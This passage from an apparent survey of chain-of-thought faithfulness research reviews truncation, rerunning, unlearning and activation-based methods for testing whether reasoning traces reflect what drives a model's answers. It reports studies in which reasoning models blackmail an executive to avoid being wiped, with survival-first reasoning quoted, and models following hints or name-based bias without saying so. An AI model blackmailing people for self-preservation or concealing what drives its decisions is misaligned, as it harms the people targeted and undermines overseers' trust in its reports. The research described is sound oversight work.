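In a fourth test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole trace with dots. Accuracy didn't rise, so the model wasn't just benefiting from the extra computation that a longer text allows. They had no independent record of how the model reached its answers, so they treated each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that a trace is faithful.

### Removing a step that comes back

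These tests remove the end of a trace or all of it. Testing a single step from the middle is harder, because the model may write it again after it is deleted. If researchers delete the sentence "The patient has diabetes", the model can still read that fact in the question and mention it two sentences later. If the answer then stays the same, the step may still have mattered.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by rerunning the model. In their scenario, an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to wipe it that afternoon. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and had the model regenerate the rest of the trace 100 times from each sentence. They counted how often they had to intervene before a sentence's content stopped reappearing, then compared the outcomes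 once it was gone.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove. Removing them took about one to four attempts and hardly changed what the model did. Sentences that laid out a plan had larger effects. This evidence suggests that the remark about survival overstated the role of self-preservation in the blackmail, though a reader would probably take it as the motive.

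However, the emails about the shutdown stayed in the prompt, so the threat could still have influenced the plan even if no sentence in the reasoning mentioned survival. Macar and colleagues also warn that a model's activations may represent something its text doesn't show. They call the result suggestive, not definitive.

### Sentences the model wouldn't have written

Macar and colleagues tested how much it matters that edited traces contain such sentences. They inserted some that might discourage blackmail, for instance by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some of these themselves and took others from different traces. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and picked ones with the intended meaning.

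The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. The sentences the models had generated for that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail altogether. Part of the difference may come from content, because a sentence written for one moment can be more specific than a general remark about ethics. Even so, a researcher who inserts a handwritten sentence and sees no change hasn't shown that the trace is irrelevant to the answer. Judgment analysts have a similar problem when they create hypothetical patients with combinations of cues that doctors would never see in practice.

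Rerunning the model avoids inserting text it didn't write, but it takes a lot of computing power. It also works less well when the model writes a certain sentence in nearly every run, because researchers then have few traces without that sentence to compare.

### Which steps readers think mattered

Du and colleagues tested whether readers' opinions about which steps in a trace mattered match the steps' measured effects. They used the reruns described earlier, in which small Qwen3 models continued their math solutions 50 times from every step. Each of three models solved 180 problems from six sets ten times with its thinking mode off. The smallest model also solved problems from three of the sets with thinking on.

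They define a step's importance as its *advantage*:

advantage = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from just before it)

The sentence about a misplaced point A raised the chance from about 52 to 94 percent, so its advantage is 42 points. A step counts as *consequential* if its advantage is probably larger than 10 points in either direction. Fifty runs before and after a step can miss a change of nearly 30 points, so the researchers pooled the runs from neighboring steps where the chance had stayed level. With thinking off, only about 2 percent of the steps in the smallest model's solutions were consequential.

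The readers in this study were four Qwen language models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They read each solution and rated the advantage of its steps from −1 to 1. Du and colleagues scored the models on how well their ratings ranked the consequential steps above the rest. Even a perfect reader couldn't score perfectly, because the measured advantages contain chance error. To estimate the best achievable score, the researchers checked how well the advantages measured from one half of the reruns predicted which steps were consequential in the other half.

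The best reader scored about a ninth of what was achievable on one group of problems and a sixth on another. The researchers then trained the same four models on measured results from other solutions. The table shows how many of the steps that these trained readers ranked in the top 0.5 percent really were consequential:

| Solution ends in | Familiar problem sets | Best achievable | New problem set | Best achievable |
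|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 55–60% | 61–62% | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Correct answer | 8–16% | 72% | 18–29% | 56% |

(The estimates of what is achievable are conservative, so a reader can exceed them.)

Picking steps at random would have been right about 2 percent of the time, so the text carried some information. In wrong solutions, though, some of the readers' success may have come from an easy clue, because the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer. In correct solutions, steps in which the model expressed uncertainty or checked its work were consequential most often, but the readers mostly couldn't tell which of these steps had changed anything.

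A reader's rating is much like a stated weight, and the advantage is much like a measured one. Estimating the best achievable score serves the same purpose as correcting the Plymouth correlations for noisy weights. But the readers were more like Nisbett and Wilson's observers than like the doctors, because they judged from the outside. The smallest reader was the same model that had written many of the solutions, although it read them with thinking on. Larger readers generally did better, so there is no sign that the model had special insight into its own steps.

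The measure also gives a necessary step an advantage of zero if the model would get it right in every run, as it might when working out part of a logical expression. Similarly, a patient's sex gets no measured weight if every patient in the study is a woman. Readers can't easily allow for this, so their low scores show that they couldn't tell where the outcome was still open, not that they misunderstood the argument.

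Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) make a similar comparison between steps in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that the text needs to justify it, then measure how much the model relies on those steps and how much on the rest of the trace. In an invented example, a model would write a certain step with a probability of 10 percent given only the question, 40 percent given the supporting steps as well, and 80 percent given everything it has written so far. The supporting steps account for two of the three doublings in probability, so a third of the dependence is on the rest of the trace. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to be less certain when their answers depended more on text outside the supporting steps, but those answers weren't consistently more likely to be wrong.

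### Removing knowledge instead of words

Deleting "rest is good for health" from a trace doesn't remove that fact from the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, so the fact may still affect its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the parameters. They took one sentence of a trace at a time and trained the model to give that sentence's content words a lower probability, which is called *unlearning*. Then they asked the question again without letting the model write any reasoning. If the answer changed, they counted the sentence as a faithful account of something the model had used.

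They also checked that they hadn't simply damaged the model. On average, it gave the same answers as before unlearning to about 95 to 99 percent of other questions from the same set, and its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.3 points. Those checks can't rule out that unlearning one sentence also weakened related knowledge that wasn't in the trace.

The experiment covered four models and four sets of questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed the answer for a larger share of traces than adding a mistake did. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on OpenBookQA, for example, unlearning changed the answer for 44 percent of traces and adding a mistake for 18 percent. Tutek and colleagues conclude that editing the text may underestimate faithfulness. They regard their own figures as a lower bound too, because an unchanged answer doesn't necessarily mean the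 trace is unfaithful. The unlearning may have failed, or the model may have had another good way to reach the answer.

Participants' ratings of how well each step supported the model's answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that step. Excluding steps whose unlearning had made the answer more likely raised the correlation to 0.27. Because participants rated support rather than influence, they may have judged the arguments correctly without identifying which ones affected the model's answer.

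The test covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. When Zaman and Srivastava applied it to traces that didn't mention a hint, they could include only cases where the model chose the hinted answer even without writing a trace. The test therefore excludes questions on which the reasoning changed the answer, where the text had the most influence. It also suits general knowledge better than the facts of a case. Researchers can try to make a model unlearn that diabetes raises the risk of heart disease, but the model will still read in the prompt that the patient has diabetes.

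### Training for one kind of faithfulness

If text edits and unlearning measured the same property, a model that improved on one should improve on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions. They sampled several traces for each question, scored them on one test, and trained the model on the highest-scoring traces. Some versions of the training also contrasted these with the lowest-scoring traces. They then scored the trained model on the other tests.

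Training on a text-editing test raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, but by very different amounts. On OpenBookQA, training on the test with dots produced 83 percent of the gain that came from training on unlearning directly, while training on the test with added mistakes produced about a fifth. Training on unlearning also raised the text-based scores in 47 of 55 cases. All the gains were small, and even direct training on the unlearning score raised it by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

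The text-editing tests agreed less well with one another. Training on one test improved the score on another in 96 of 144 cases, whereas random changes would have done so in about half. Training on the added-mistakes test lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the paraphrasing test rewards a model for ignoring changes to the text, while the other tests reward it for reacting to them.

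It is also unclear what the models learned. Before training, one model chose a spa trip as the best way to improve health, but wrote that a spa might not improve health much. After training, it cited the question's statement that rest is good for health. The new text fits the answer better, and Sun and colleagues attribute most of the gains on the text-editing tests to this kind of agreement. A model could learn to write reasons that fit its answers without getting better at describing what produced them. Sun and colleagues don't claim to have shown that any of the tests measures faithfulness itself.

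### Comparing the trace with the model's activations

Another approach looks for signs of unfaithfulness in the model's internal computation. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) feed a question and its trace through a model and translate the activations at each layer into the words they make the model more likely to write. They compare faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question to find words that tend to distinguish the two. A simple classifier then labels new traces using the strength of those words and how it changes through the layers and along the trace.

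They tested this method, called VERITAS, on five collections of traces that already had labels. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing gives 50 percent. These are averages over the five collections, with two different models reading the traces:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 75% | 74% |
| Probe on the last part of the trace | 64% | 64% |
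| Early answering | 61% | 56% |
| Small language model judging the text | 58% | 50% |

In one collection, the unfaithful traces were those that followed a misleading hint without acknowledging it, a kind of omission that text edits can't detect. Early answering scored 54 and 52 percent on this collection, barely better than chance, while VERITAS scored 85 and 88 percent.

But VERITAS doesn't check a trace against the computation that produced it. Wang and colleagues ran the traces, most of them written by other models, through Qwen or Llama, so the activations show how one model processes another's text. The labels in the other four collections came from experts who judged the traces, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument they partly measure plausibility. VERITAS may have learned to recognize text that looks unfaithful, which would still be useful for screening traces but wouldn't confirm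 that a particular trace is faithful.

### Influences that the text carries without naming

A trace can name the right cue and still have no effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen3 model 100 moral questions with and without a hint about what an expert thought. At least one step affected the answer in 58 percent of the traces without the hint but only 15 percent of those with it, because the hinted model usually settled on the expert's answer before it wrote anything. If a trace with no such step credits the expert, it would pass a hint test but fail an editing test, since the sentence giving credit makes no measurable difference to the answer.

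Zaman and Srivastava found that the reverse also happens, and a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. To see where in the trace this influence arises, Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a professor's opinion made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they found a trace that followed the hint without mentioning it, then pasted more and more of it under the same question without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually along the trace, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when it had seen a hint. The professor's opinion had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Such a trace would pass an editing test even though it would fail a hint test.

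The same can happen with a cue that nobody planted as a test. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants whose resumes were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. Certain remarks in the traces, such as that an applicant was overqualified, made rejection more likely, and how often the model wrote them depended partly on the name. Using a regression to compare Black women's names with White men's, the researchers attributed 77.5 percent of the name's effect on the decision to which sentences appeared in the trace, but the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight resumes.

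A model's statement that an applicant is overqualified may be a cause of the rejection, while the applicant's name influenced whether the model made that statement. Deleting the statement would show that it affected the decision, but to detect the name's influence, researchers have to change the name in the prompt.
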